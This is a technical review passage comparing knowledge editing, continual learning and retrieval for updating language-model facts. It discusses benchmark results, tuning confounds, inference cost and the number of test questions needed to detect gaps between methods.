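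WikiBigEdit found the opposite effect of rank, with LoRA adapters of rank 4 learning better and forgetting less than adapters of rank 64. Replay could explain the difference. A larger adapter would give a model more room to store old facts if it kept training on them, but without that replay, the extra room would mainly make it easier for new facts to overwrite old ones. The studies also used different models and numbers of facts, and neither tested this explanation directly.

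Choi's evidence that final-month results are misleading is strong for these two schemes, because it comes from testing the same training runs at different times. The size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain, because the models have only 1 to 3 billion parameters and one kind of fact dominates the data. On the largest model, Llama-3.2-3B, the hierarchy's lead over rank-8 replay was only 0.6 points, and Choi didn't test rank 72 there. The results for ranks 16, 32 and 64 also come from a single run each.

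Choi also tested methods from the other families. Retrieval kept 99.9% accuracy on past facts but lost 5 points on unrelated trivia. In a separate test of WISE with 200 edits, every edit worked when Choi tested it immediately. After all 200, the model scored 39% on them, about the same as the unedited model. This conflicts with WikiBigEdit, where WISE still performed about as well as retrieval after that many edits. The two tests used different models, facts and scoring, and Choi limits the finding to one implementation of WISE. Either way, testing each edit only right after making it would have given WISE a perfect score in Choi's test, even though the model retained almost none of the edits.

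### Eight methods with the same budget per stage

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on one model, Qwen3-8B, and measured accuracy on every stage after each update. None of the eight is a parameter editor or an ordinary retrieval system, so the study compares kinds of continual adaptation and can't rank knowledge editing, continual learning and retrieval against each other.

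| Approach | Methods | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | GEPA, ACE | Written instructions or notes, revised in the light of earlier answers |
| Supervised training | SFT, SDFT | All the weights; SDFT also pulls the model towards its own earlier behaviour |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | All the weights, guided by which of the model's own answers score well |
| Context compression | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A small trained component that stands in for long text, or selected weights that adjust to each input |

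The protocol sets the same computing budget per stage for every method, but in practice only the four methods that use supervised training or reinforcement learning are closely matched. All four use 500 examples and about 16 training steps per stage, though three of them also generate eight answers to each question. Cartridges trains on 8,192 generated questions and answers per stage, In-place TTT takes 50 steps, and the prompt methods call models through an online service.

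No method tested did best under every kind of change. In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA's accuracy on finance rose by almost 40% during the finance stage but fell nearly to its starting level after the biology stage. A single test of finance accuracy would therefore have shown a large gain or almost none, depending on which of those stages it followed. SDFT learned more slowly but was the only method to finish with scores at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

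The ranking changed when the stages consisted of updated facts, which Harrington and colleagues took from four snapshots of Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA did best on changed facts, with 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO improved on changed facts without the same loss on unchanged facts.

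An appendix weakens this second result. Many of the "changes" in the data were only differences in formatting, so Harrington and colleagues removed them and also gave credit for partly correct answers. SDFT then did no harm to unchanged facts but learned no new ones. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the base model. Each stage had only 50 test questions on changed facts, which gives a standard error of up to about 0.06, so the gain of 0.05 could be due to chance. The three subjects are therefore better evidence than the Wikipedia facts that different changes suit different methods.

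### What a single final score can show

A final score measures a model's accuracy after a certain number of updates, at a certain point in its maintenance schedule. That is enough to reject a method that has collapsed, as MEMIT had in WikiBigEdit. It may also be enough for a company that releases a model right after consolidation and doesn't change it until the next release.

A final score can't distinguish facts the model never learned from facts it learned and then forgot. If a model answers 60% of March's questions correctly in December, it may have learned 60% of the facts and kept them all, or learned 95% and lost more than a third of those. The first model needs better training, while the second needs something like replay. Researchers have to test in March as well to tell the two cases apart.

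A final score also doesn't predict how a method will perform after more updates. WISE's result after 500 updates did not indicate its result after 10,000, and nobody knows how MedKIT's methods would rank after ten times as many trials.

Averaging accuracy over time prevents a well-timed test from favoring one method, but the average can hide a month in which the model was unusable. A curve showing accuracy after every step avoids both problems. Choi would declare a winner only if one method leads at every date, adapter rank and form of question that the researchers chose in advance. Replay at rank 72 would fail this test because it led in 23 of the 24 months but not in month 6. In such cases, Choi suggests that researchers report which method wins under which conditions.

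## Base models, tuning and cost

In Choi's tests, the best training scheme depended on the adapter's rank. Researchers choose rank and many other settings before a comparison starts, along with the base model and which costs to count. Few studies keep these choices the same across knowledge editing, continual learning and retrieval, partly because the methods themselves make this difficult.

### Why outside researchers use small open models

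Most editing methods and LoRA need access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't run them on a model available only through an online service. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but the customer can't choose which matrix to train. Outside researchers who want to use one base model for all three families therefore have to pick one with downloadable weights.

Hardware further limits the choice of base model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes of memory, and one with 72 billion takes up 144. Liu and colleagues ran the experiments in *RAG or Learning?* on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. For MedKIT, Thede and colleagues used models of 4 or 8 billion parameters and one or two processors per run, but their 225 runs still took about 7,200 processor-hours, an average of 32 per run.

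Liu and colleagues tested editing and LoRA only on LLaMA-3.1-8B but retrieval on stronger models too, so a reader could mistake the effect of a better model for that of a better method. On the study's overall score, plain retrieval with GPT-4o reached 47.5 and LoRA with LLaMA 32.2, a gap of 15.3 points. Plain retrieval with LLaMA reached 38.7, so 6.5 points of the gap come from changing the method and 8.8 from changing the model. GPT-4o with no update at all scored 30.3, nearly as much as LLaMA after LoRA training.

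### What a stronger model changes

Small models may also understate methods that depend on reading and reasoning. The same study has good evidence of this in its two forms of retrieval. These are the scores on the 513 single-date questions, in per cent:

| Base model | Plain retrieval | Agentic search (ReAct) | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 64.5 | −15.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 84.0 | 91.6 | +7.6 |
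| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 93.4 | +6.6 |

Agentic search makes answers to simple dated questions worse with the 8B model but better with the other two models, so a study limited to the 8B model would have missed the benefit. A weak model can misjudge whether the facts it has found contain the answer, or write a poor next query. The prompt also demands a strict machine-readable format, so some of LLaMA's losses may come from badly formatted replies rather than poor reasoning. Liu and colleagues don't separate these two causes.

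Earlier results also suggest that larger models use retrieved text better. In Walters, Chen and Toni's tests, the 8B model sometimes stuck to an outdated claim even with the correct page in its prompt, while the 31B model never did. Thede and colleagues limit their conclusion about agentic search in MedKIT to "the given model scale". Retrieval over difficult documents, such as trial reports, would probably work better with larger models than it did in MedKIT, although better reading doesn't help when the search finds the wrong report.

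Larger models can also take many updates to their weights. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a fine-tuning method that sustained 100,000 edits and worked on models of up to 72 billion parameters without loss of general abilities. The paper describes this as ten times beyond earlier practice. The collapse of some editing methods on 8B models after a few hundred edits is therefore a poor guide to what weight changes can achieve. Researchers would have to run retrieval on the same model to rank the families at 72 billion parameters.

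### Results that hold for one small model and not another

The choice of base model can reverse a ranking, even among small models. On MedKIT's update questions, MEMIT gained 45.4 points with Qwen-3-4B, while BM25 gained 12.6. With Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT lost 8.4 points, while BM25 gained 10.8.

In WikiBigEdit, Thede and colleagues found a similar split. LoRA without merging raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the update questions from 49.9% to 63.1% but lowered Mistral-7B's from 48.8% to 29.2%. Excluding Mistral would raise the method's average from 52.8% to 58.7%. With merging, Mistral reached 61.8%, so it was able to learn the facts.

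Thede and colleagues conclude from MedKIT that the method matters more than the model. This holds for methods such as SEEKR, whose gain on the update questions stayed between 60 and 69 points on all five models, but not for MEMIT or GRACE. GRACE's gain ranged from 5 to 65 points across the models.

### How fine-tuning came to look weak

Papers on knowledge editing often include fine-tuning as a baseline, and it usually performs worse than the editing methods. Two papers from 2025 attribute much of this gap to how researchers set up the fine-tuning.

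Yang and colleagues blame the order of training. Earlier tests trained the model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next and never went back. After the model learned that Berg runs Acme, each later fact could overwrite this. Ordinary fine-tuning instead goes over the whole set several times, adjusting the weights for a small group of facts at each step. Training in that order improved the results substantially. Yang and colleagues also found that researchers had been training the wrong parts of the model because they had copied the choice from other editing methods. Going over the facts repeatedly requires keeping them all, so a company that adds one fact a day would have to store the old ones and train on them again.

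Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, looked at updates that come as free text instead of triples. They varied four factors:

- Training can count the model's errors at a single prediction position or at every token of the new text.
- It can change one middle layer or all layers.
- Within a layer, it can change the attention step or the feed-forward step.
- The training text can include or omit the chat template, which is the set of markers that a chat model expects around a user's message.

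The next table shows how much each factor mattered for Llama-3-8B on AKEW-Loc (CF), a set of 975 invented updates. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how similar in meaning the model's answers are to the expected ones, so it isn't a percentage of correct answers. It is an average over the original questions, paraphrases and unrelated questions.

| Factor | Worse choice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
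| Tokens counted | One position: 37.6 | Every token: 85.1 |
| Layers | All: 13.3 | One: 85.1 |
| Part of the layer | Attention: 84.5 | Feed-forward: 85.1 |
| Chat template (AdaLoRA) | Without: 71.2 | With: 86.6 |

The last row uses AdaLoRA because the paper's scores for direct fine-tuning without a template are identical to AlphaEdit's scores on another model, evidently by mistake. The first two factors determine whether a method is useless or strong. The best recipe for direct fine-tuning trains on every token and changes only the second feed-forward matrix of one layer, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits.

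With this recipe, fine-tuning beat AnyEdit, the strongest specialised editor, by 6.8 points on AKEW-Loc (CF) with Llama-3. That figure averages two similarity scores, one for meaning and one for wording. When Xiong and colleagues made 100 edits at once, the lead over the best specialised editor grew to 10.8 points. They chose the recipe from results on this same dataset and model, which could have inflated its scores. But the leads with Qwen2.5-7B, calculated in the same way, were 8.2 and 8.5 points on the two datasets, so the advantage isn't limited to the dataset and model used to choose the recipe. The smallest lead, 2.0 points, was with Llama-3 on the other dataset.

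The comparison may have been unfair to AnyEdit in turn. AnyEdit's paper reports a wording score of 82.6 on paraphrased questions with Qwen, but Xiong and colleagues measured 51.3 in what they describe as the same setup. Fine-tuning scored 97.0, which is about 46 points above Xiong and colleagues' figure for AnyEdit and about 14 above the figure in AnyEdit's paper.

### Settings that don't suit every method

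Giving every method the same setting can still favour one over another. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues varied how many edits they made at once. MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch and got sharply worse as the batches shrank, while the fine-tuning method FT-M showed the opposite trend, so any shared batch size favours one of the two. They suggest this is because FT-M minimises the average error over a batch, which can sacrifice individual facts, whereas MEMIT works out a change for each fact before combining them.

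The best tuning method can also change with the number of edits. For a single edit, AdaLoRA scored 86.6 in tests by Xiong and colleagues, slightly above direct fine-tuning. For 100 edits at once, AdaLoRA fell to 37.7, while direct fine-tuning still scored 81.5.

Better settings can't fix every method, though. In WikiBigEdit, Thede and colleagues tested whether batch size explained MEMIT's collapse. With batches of 1, 1,000 or 5,000 edits, MEMIT did well on the first batch and collapsed on later ones. With all 10,000 edits in one batch, it stayed stable but was less accurate than the model before any update.

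### Who gets tuned

In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu and colleagues left ROME, MEMIT and WISE at the settings from their original papers, but chose the settings for their own method, Chronos, that worked best on validation data. They report that Chronos isn't very sensitive to these settings, so tuning probably gave it only a small advantage. The lack of tuning may have hurt the editing methods more. ROME's original settings, for instance, were for older GPT models, and the best layer to edit can differ between models.

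MedKIT comes closer to tuning every method with equal effort. Thede and colleagues searched a grid of settings for each combination of method, model and update schedule, which took about 1,000 processor-hours on top of the main experiments. They tuned on trials from 2010 and tested on trials from 2025 onward, so they did not fit the settings to the test questions. They kept the settings with the highest accuracy on the update question, but rejected any with a locality score below 0.4 if an alternative with better locality existed.

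This remedy has three limits. The first is that only three of the five models were tuned, and their settings were copied to the two medical models. GRACE gained 59.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B but only 4.8 on the medical model Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B. That model also had the large losses of locality under continual learning. Copying the settings may have contributed to both problems, but it isn't enough to cause them on its own, because MedGemma-4B also used copied settings and had neither.

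The selection rule also scored only the original wording, not paraphrases, so the search did not favor a wide radius for GRACE's edits. This might partly explain why GRACE gained almost nothing on paraphrases, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, because GRACE did just as badly on them in He and colleagues' tests.

With retrieval, every model received three abstracts. Thede and colleagues fixed the number to keep the retrieval results comparable and the prompts short. A larger number might have caught more of the right abstracts, but it might also have added misleading ones. Even perfect search would have closed only a third of BM25's gap to fine-tuning on the update question, so the lack of tuning can't explain retrieval's low rank on that question.

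### Four kinds of cost

A method uses resources when developers tune it, when they add a fact, when a user asks a question, and for as long as the system has to store its data. Studies that report a single figure for resource use usually leave out at least one of these.

The work of an update includes preparing the input, such as the questions and answers about Acme's news that fine-tuning needs. Retrieval can index the press release as it is in almost no time, but every question then requires a search and a longer prompt. The company has to tune a method only once for each base model. When it replaces the model, it has to tune the method and apply all the updates again, though it can keep its document collection.

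Retrieval needs little storage at the scale of current benchmarks. WikiBigEdit's store has 506,035 questions, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. At four bytes per number, the embeddings take up about 1.6 gigabytes, a tenth of the space that an 8B model needs.

### What the measured times mean

WikiBigEdit (Thede et al.) found that retrieval at most doubled the time needed to answer a question, while LoRA added almost no time. Putting 100 stored question-answer pairs in the prompt instead of one tripled the time. These figures depend on very short entries. The benchmark's 6.9 million tokens average about 14 per pair, so the two pairs in a normal prompt added fewer than 30 tokens. A system that retrieves whole press releases would have to process much more text. However, part of the extra time was spent on the search itself, which takes equally long whichever model answers, so it would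 be a smaller share of the total with a larger model.

MedKIT's timings show a much wider range. Thede and colleagues timed the updated models on 50 cases, each with eight questions. The faster methods, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit, IKE, the three LoRA methods and retrieval, took roughly 2 to 10 seconds per case, or about 0.3 to 1.3 seconds per question. Retrieval was at the slower end of that range because its prompts were longer. GRACE, MEMOIR and WISE took roughly 100 to 500 seconds per case, or about 13 to 63 seconds per question.

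Much of this gap comes from the software that ran the models. The fast group used vLLM, a program designed to serve many requests efficiently. GRACE, MEMOIR and WISE intervene in the model's computation, which vLLM didn't support, so they ran on a slower general-purpose library from Hugging Face. Results from the Gemma models support this explanation, because vLLM couldn't run those models reliably and all their timings fell in the slow group, including those for methods that were fast on other models.

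These methods also add little arithmetic. WISE adds a copy of one feed-forward matrix, which in Llama-3.1-8B has about 59 million parameters, or 0.7% of the model's total. Using it should add roughly 1% to the computation, rather than multiply it by ten or more. The timings are therefore weak evidence that memory-based editing is inherently slow. A company that wants to use WISE now still has to accept the slow software or write something better, so the slowdown matters when comparing finished systems.

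The time per update also ranged from almost zero for adding a document to an index to more than 100 seconds for WISE. Thede and colleagues conclude that answering questions takes up most of the total time for nearly every method. This conclusion depends on how many questions users ask per update.

### When an expensive update pays for itself

Leaving aside tuning and storage, the total cost over some period is

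total cost = U × c + Q × q,

where U is the number of updates, c the cost of each update, Q the number of questions and q the cost of each question. A method with expensive updates and cheap questions becomes the better buy once there are enough questions. If method A has the cheaper updates and method B the cheaper questions, their costs are equal when

Q / U = (c_B − c_A) / (q_A − q_B).

The figures in the following example are invented. A company makes 1,000 updates in a month, including Acme's change of chief executive, and measures computation in seconds of processor time.

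| Method | Per update | Per question | Total for 10,000 questions | Total for 1,000,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.1 | 2 | 20,100 | 2,000,100 |
| Fine-tuning | 60 | 1 | 70,000 | 1,060,000 |
| Memory-based editing, slow software | 100 | 10 | 200,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Memory-based editing, fast software | 100 | 1.01 | 110,100 | 1,110,000 |

Retrieval and fine-tuning cost the same at (60 − 0.1) / (2 − 1) = 59.9 questions per update, or 59,900 questions in the month. Retrieval costs less than a third as much as fine-tuning with 10,000 questions, but nearly twice as much with a million. At a million questions, better software moves memory-based editing from the most expensive method to almost the cheapest, without any change to the method itself.

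Including tuning time makes the comparison more favourable to retrieval. If the company uses 100 processor-hours (360,000 seconds) to find good settings for fine-tuning and none for retrieval, the break-even point for the first month rises to 419,900 questions.

The count covers all questions, including those unrelated to any update, because a system that always searches spends time searching for every one. If it searches for only one question in ten, retrieval's average time per question falls to 1.1 seconds and the break-even point without tuning rises tenfold, to 599 questions per update. A system that can tell when it needs to search therefore saves time as well as protecting old answers.

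The formula also assumes that every update takes the same amount of compute, which may not hold with replay. Under Choi's cumulative replay, the model trains each month on all the facts so far. If every month brings equally many facts, 24 months of this take 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 times the first month's compute, compared with 24 times for training on the new facts alone. A two-year estimate based on the first month would therefore be too low by a factor of 12.5.

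A low total is also of little use if the answers are wrong. At a million questions, fine-tuning in the example takes 1.06 seconds per question and retrieval takes 2.00. If fine-tuning answers 50% correctly and retrieval 95%, each takes about 2.1 seconds per correct answer, but fine-tuning gives ten times as many wrong answers.

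## What a unified evaluation would need to measure

Two recent benchmarks, UniEdit and KnowledgeSmith, are presented as unified, but neither covers knowledge editing, continual learning and retrieval together. UniEdit combines the criteria earlier benchmarks used to judge editing. KnowledgeSmith compares editing with unlearning, which removes information from a trained model. A comparison of all three approaches could reuse parts of both benchmarks.

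### UniEdit: ten criteria for editing

Earlier editing benchmarks each tested a few consequences of an edit, such as reversed or multi-step questions. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines ten such criteria in 311,142 entries from Wikidata across 25 fields. Each entry has a fact to insert, a question that depends on it and a question whose answer should stay the same.

A program builds each question from a short chain of connected triples. The question tests locality if the chain contains only part of the edited triple or none of it, and generalisation if it contains the whole triple. For example, one edit states that the meteorite Alkali comes from Nevada, and the test asks for the lowest temperature recorded in the place where Alkali was discovered. A single question can also combine criteria, for instance by reversing the relation and using another name for the subject.

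Chen and colleagues tested seven methods on three models. The table gives their main results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages. SERAC stores edits and passes matching questions to a second, small model, and T-Patcher adds neurons to the last layer.

| Method | Update accuracy | Generalisation | Locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.68 | 51.81 | 100.00 | 65.16 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.00 | 69.00 | 93.54 | 87.51 |
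| IKE | 93.54 | 89.52 | 80.79 | 87.95 |
| SERAC | 98.96 | 83.66 | 84.25 | 88.96 |
| GRACE | 99.92 | 51.89 | 99.97 | 83.93 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.09 | 55.10 | 98.72 | 79.30 |
| ROME | 75.81 | 51.38 | 95.12 | 74.10 |
| T-Patcher | 73.03 | 49.83 | 83.27 | 68.71 |

The unedited model scores 51.81% on generalisation, probably in part because the scoring only requires the answer's tokens to be among the model's five most probable. ROME and GRACE score within half a point of that, so their edits barely helped the model answer questions that use the new fact indirectly. Most methods did even worse when a question combined several criteria.

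UniEdit includes IKE and a simple form of fine-tuning, but not document retrieval or any continual-learning method. Its facts are true statements from Wikidata with no date of change, so a model may have learned some of them in training.

### KnowledgeSmith: editing and unlearning

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, treat editing and unlearning as one optimisation problem. Both look for new weights that minimise

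T + λ₁P + λ₂R,

where T measures how far the model is from the wanted answers, P how much its other answers have changed, and R the size of the change to the weights. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two count. Editing and unlearning differ only in the wanted answer. For Acme, editing aims for "Tom Berg", while unlearning aims for a neutral answer that no longer favours Ruiz.

Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate facts about biology, economics, history and physics, arranged from broad topics down to details. They then applied one editing method, AlphaEdit, and one unlearning method, ReLearn, to 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. Edits tended to spread to related facts that should have stayed the same, while unlearning often failed to reach related facts that should have changed too. In open-ended answers, the rate of unwanted spreading was 35% for editing and 15%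 for unlearning. The paper contradicts itself on whether edits to broad topics or to details spread more.

The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence. In a side test with LoRA, editing scored 25% after ten training examples, while LoRA and unlearning scored 16.7%. The questions have four options, so random guessing would also score 25% on average. That side test is KnowledgeSmith's only link to continual learning, and KnowledgeSmith does not test retrieval. Its most reusable idea is the conflict rate, which is the share of questions on which a model supports two incompatible statements, such as "Ruiz runs Acme" and "Berg runs Acme".

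### Dated facts and three information conditions

To compare all three families fairly, a laboratory would need to make the conditions equal or measure the differences. It could start from real changes that happened after the base model's cutoff, each with a date and a source document, such as Acme's press release of 3 March. It would ask the base model every question first, and would score replaced facts and new ones separately. It would also need many kinds of fact, whereas *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) uses only changes of chief executive, 208 of them over 15 years.

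Every method then runs under three information conditions. The table shows what each family receives for Acme.

| Family | Short statement | Source document | Large collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point for all | "On 3 March, Tom Berg replaced Ana Ruiz as chief executive of Acme" | The press release | The press release, unmarked among thousands of other documents |
| Knowledge editing | A triple, or a question and answer, made from the statement | The facts that an extraction program finds in the release | The facts that the same program finds in all the new documents |
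| Continual learning | Training on the statement and rewordings of it | Training on the release and rewordings of it | Training on all the new documents and rewordings of them |
| Retrieval | The statement in the prompt | The release in the prompt | A search of the whole collection |

The first two columns extend MedKIT's oracle conditions to every family. The drop from the first column to the second shows how much a method loses when it has to interpret a document, and the further drop to the third shows how much it loses when it also has to find the document. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) uses a similar design for documents that change over time. It tests models on the same questions with no document, with the right document in the prompt, and with a search over the whole corpus. It doesn't update any model's weights, so the columns for editing and continual learning would be new.

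All methods should have access to the same extracted facts, rewordings and dates. In *Engram Injection* (2026), systems with external memory receive dated records and the date of the question, while those that store facts in the weights receive no timestamps in the text. The dates alone could therefore explain a gap in their performance.

The large collection should keep its old documents, including last year's profiles of Ruiz. Small models often give outdated answers when the prompt contains an old passage beside a new one, and a collection with only new documents would hide this error. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its provinces and wards. Seven small models gave outdated answers to 2–19% of questions when the prompt contained only a new passage, and to 14–30% when it also contained an old passage of the same kind. Stating each passage's date recovered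 at most 4 points. The five other models, which already contained information about the reform, gave outdated answers in at most 5% of the cases with both passages.

### One set of questions

Every method answers the same questions under all three conditions. For Acme, they could be these:

| Measure | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Update accuracy | Who is the chief executive of Acme? | Tom Berg |
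| Generalisation: paraphrase | Who runs Acme? | Tom Berg |
| Generalisation: reversed | Which company does Tom Berg run? | Acme |
| Generalisation: two steps | Where did Acme's chief executive study? | Berg's university |
| Generalisation: open-ended | Write a short profile of Acme's management. | A text that presents Berg as the current head |
| Conflict | Does Ana Ruiz run Acme? | No |
| Earlier facts | Who ran Acme in 2020? | Ana Ruiz |
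| Locality | What does Acme make? | Pumps |

The laboratory repeats the questions after later updates to measure retention. The models answer in free text, and a judge model, checked against human graders, labels each answer as correct, outdated or wrong in some other way.

The two-step question also requires knowing where Berg studied. UniEdit first checks whether the model contains such a linking fact and, if it doesn't, temporarily edits it in. A comparison of all the families would have to give each method the missing fact in the form the condition prescribes.

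In the first two conditions, the prompt for retrieval must contain the statement or the press release for every question about Acme, even the one about pumps. If the tester added it only where it helped, the system could tell from the prompt which answers the update affects. In the third condition, the system decides when to search. The full retrieval system should also run on tests of general ability, to measure any damage that retrieval does.

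### Tuning, timing and cost

The laboratory could borrow its tuning rules from AlgoPerf, a competition between algorithms for training neural networks. As *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) explains, one track gives every entrant the same number of trials, within a range of settings the entrant chooses. The other track counts all tuning as part of the running time. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a stricter version of the second track, in which one fixed configuration has to work on all nine tasks.

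An evaluation of updating methods could use both tracks. In the first, each method might get 20 trials on changes from before the test period. In the second, each would use one configuration on every base model, which would reveal methods whose gains vary widely between models, as GRACE's did in MedKIT. The report should also give the time spent, since a trial of fine-tuning takes far more computing than a trial of a new search setting.

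The laboratory adds facts in monthly batches and tests after each batch. It reports the average over time and the full curve, so that a well-timed final test can't decide the result. It also needs a log of the updates completed before each answer, because the number of updates isn't enough. *Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 schedules for updating a model's memory while it read a long text, all with the same number of updates. The model's accuracy at finding one item in the text ranged from 19.7% to 34.2%, depending on which layers it updated most often.

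A unified evaluation would report costs alongside accuracy, with separate figures for tuning, updates, questions and storage, so that readers can put their own numbers of updates and questions into the cost formula. The cost of an update includes running the extraction program and writing the rewordings.

A unified evaluation should accept combined methods, because a company can use more than one family. Choi tested two combinations of retrieval with a LoRA adapter. One looked up old facts and used the adapter to answer questions about recent ones. It scored 98.8% on past facts, with 11,551 entries in its search index. The reverse arrangement needed only 147 entries but scored 74.6%.

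A laboratory could run all of this. Twelve methods, three information conditions, three base models and three repeats make 324 runs. Thede and colleagues used 7,200 processor-hours for MedKIT, an average of 32 per run. At that rate, the 324 runs would take about 10,400 processor-hours before tuning. More facts and more frequent tests would add to the total.

### How many questions a 5-point gap requires

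Suppose that one method truly answers 47.5% of questions correctly and another 52.5%. The laboratory wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap between two equally good methods. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of questions as

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (v₁ + v₂ − 2ρ√(v₁v₂)) / d².

Here d is the gap of 0.05. For each method, v = p(1 − p), where p is its accuracy, so v₁ and v₂ are both about 0.249. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The correlation ρ measures how much the two methods tend to succeed on the same questions.

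If each method answers its own random set of questions, the correlation ρ is zero and each method needs about 1,566 questions. If both methods answer the same questions, about 783 are enough when ρ is 0.5, and about 470 when ρ is 0.7.

Some questions are easy for both methods and others are hard for both, so if each method is tested on a separate set, one can look better only because it drew more easy questions. Using the same questions for both removes this advantage. In the case with 783 questions, the methods would both be right or both be wrong on about 586. Of the other 197, only the better method would be right on about 118, and only the worse one on about 79. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard choice for such data, uses only these disagreements.

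Kotawala found that sharing questions reduced the number of questions required by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. The reduction may be smaller between families, because an unusual company name, for example, makes a fact easy to search for but not necessarily easy to learn in training. A small pilot study could estimate ρ before the laboratory chooses the number of questions.

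Many existing tests are too small to detect such gaps. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) tests updates with 200 new facts, which is enough to detect a gap of about 10 points when accuracy is near 50% and the correlation is 0.5. MedKIT's 283 test updates are enough to detect a gap of about 8 points on a single model.

Asking more questions about the same facts adds limited information, because a method that never learned about Berg will probably fail on all the paraphrases too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this kind of overlap by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. The laboratory should therefore plan for about 800 facts, rather than 800 questions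 about 100 facts.

Comparing twelve methods requires more facts still, because they form 66 pairs. Dividing the 5% risk of a false positive equally among the pairs raises the requirement from 783 facts to about 1,770. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, covers sample-size calculations and less conservative corrections for multiple comparisons. These numbers don't account for differences between training runs, so the protocol repeats each run three times.

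### Whether a single ranking means anything

Even with enough facts, one could object that ranking the families is meaningless because they serve different purposes. A company that has to correct one false answer in a model running offline may want an edit. One that needs a model to learn a new field may want further training, and a newspaper that has to show its sources will want retrieval.

The objection is right about a single overall score. In UniEdit's average, GRACE reaches 83.93 although it adds almost nothing to generalisation, and a model without any edit gets 65.16. The winner also depends on the weights. These are the leading methods when the Llama-3.1 results above are averaged in four ways:

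| Weighting of the three measures | Method with the highest average |
|---|---|
| All equal | SERAC |
| Generalisation counts double | IKE |
| Locality counts double | Fine-tuning of one layer |
| Locality counts triple | GRACE |

Some comparisons are still possible when purposes differ. If one method is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one, anyone who cares only about those measures has no reason to choose the other. The methods that no other method beats in this way form the Pareto frontier. Choi recommends reporting a frontier of retention, stability and cost when no method is best throughout, and *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) applies the same idea to chatbots that users have compared on several kinds of task.

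In the UniEdit results, five of the seven methods are on the frontier. ROME is not, because AlphaEdit beats it on all three measures, and T-Patcher is not, because fine-tuning beats it on all three. The unedited model is also on the frontier, because no method can beat its perfect locality.

Minimum standards can remove such useless entries. Before seeing the results, Zhao and colleagues set separate thresholds for learning a fact, retaining it and leaving other answers unchanged (locality). A method has to pass all three, so a high score on one can't make up for failure on another. In their tests, all six selected LoRA settings passed on learning, but none passed on retention or locality. At all 13 of its settings, ROME passed on learning and retention but failed on locality.

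A unified evaluation needs a separate frontier for each information condition. Otherwise, a method given the short statement could displace one that had to find the press release. Results on one benchmark also may not hold on another. With GPT-2 XL, Zhao and colleagues found that MEMIT's locality was 2.6 points better than ROME's on CounterFact but 7.5 points worse on zsRE.

Adding measures also makes the frontier less selective. If 12 methods had random, unrelated scores on each measure, about 3 of them would be on the frontier with two measures and about 9 with five. A laboratory therefore has to choose a few measures in advance, and that choice reflects a view of what matters.

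The frontier also doesn't show how much damage a gain in accuracy justifies. In the UniEdit results, IKE scores 20.5 points higher than fine-tuning on generalisation and 12.8 points lower on locality. Suppose these scores carried over to real use, every error did equal harm, and users asked only these two kinds of question. IKE would then do less total harm than fine-tuning if more than about 38% of the questions depended on an update. A company can estimate that share from its own records, but it still has to decide whether a wrong answer about Acme's new chief executive is as bad as a new mistake about something the model used to get right.
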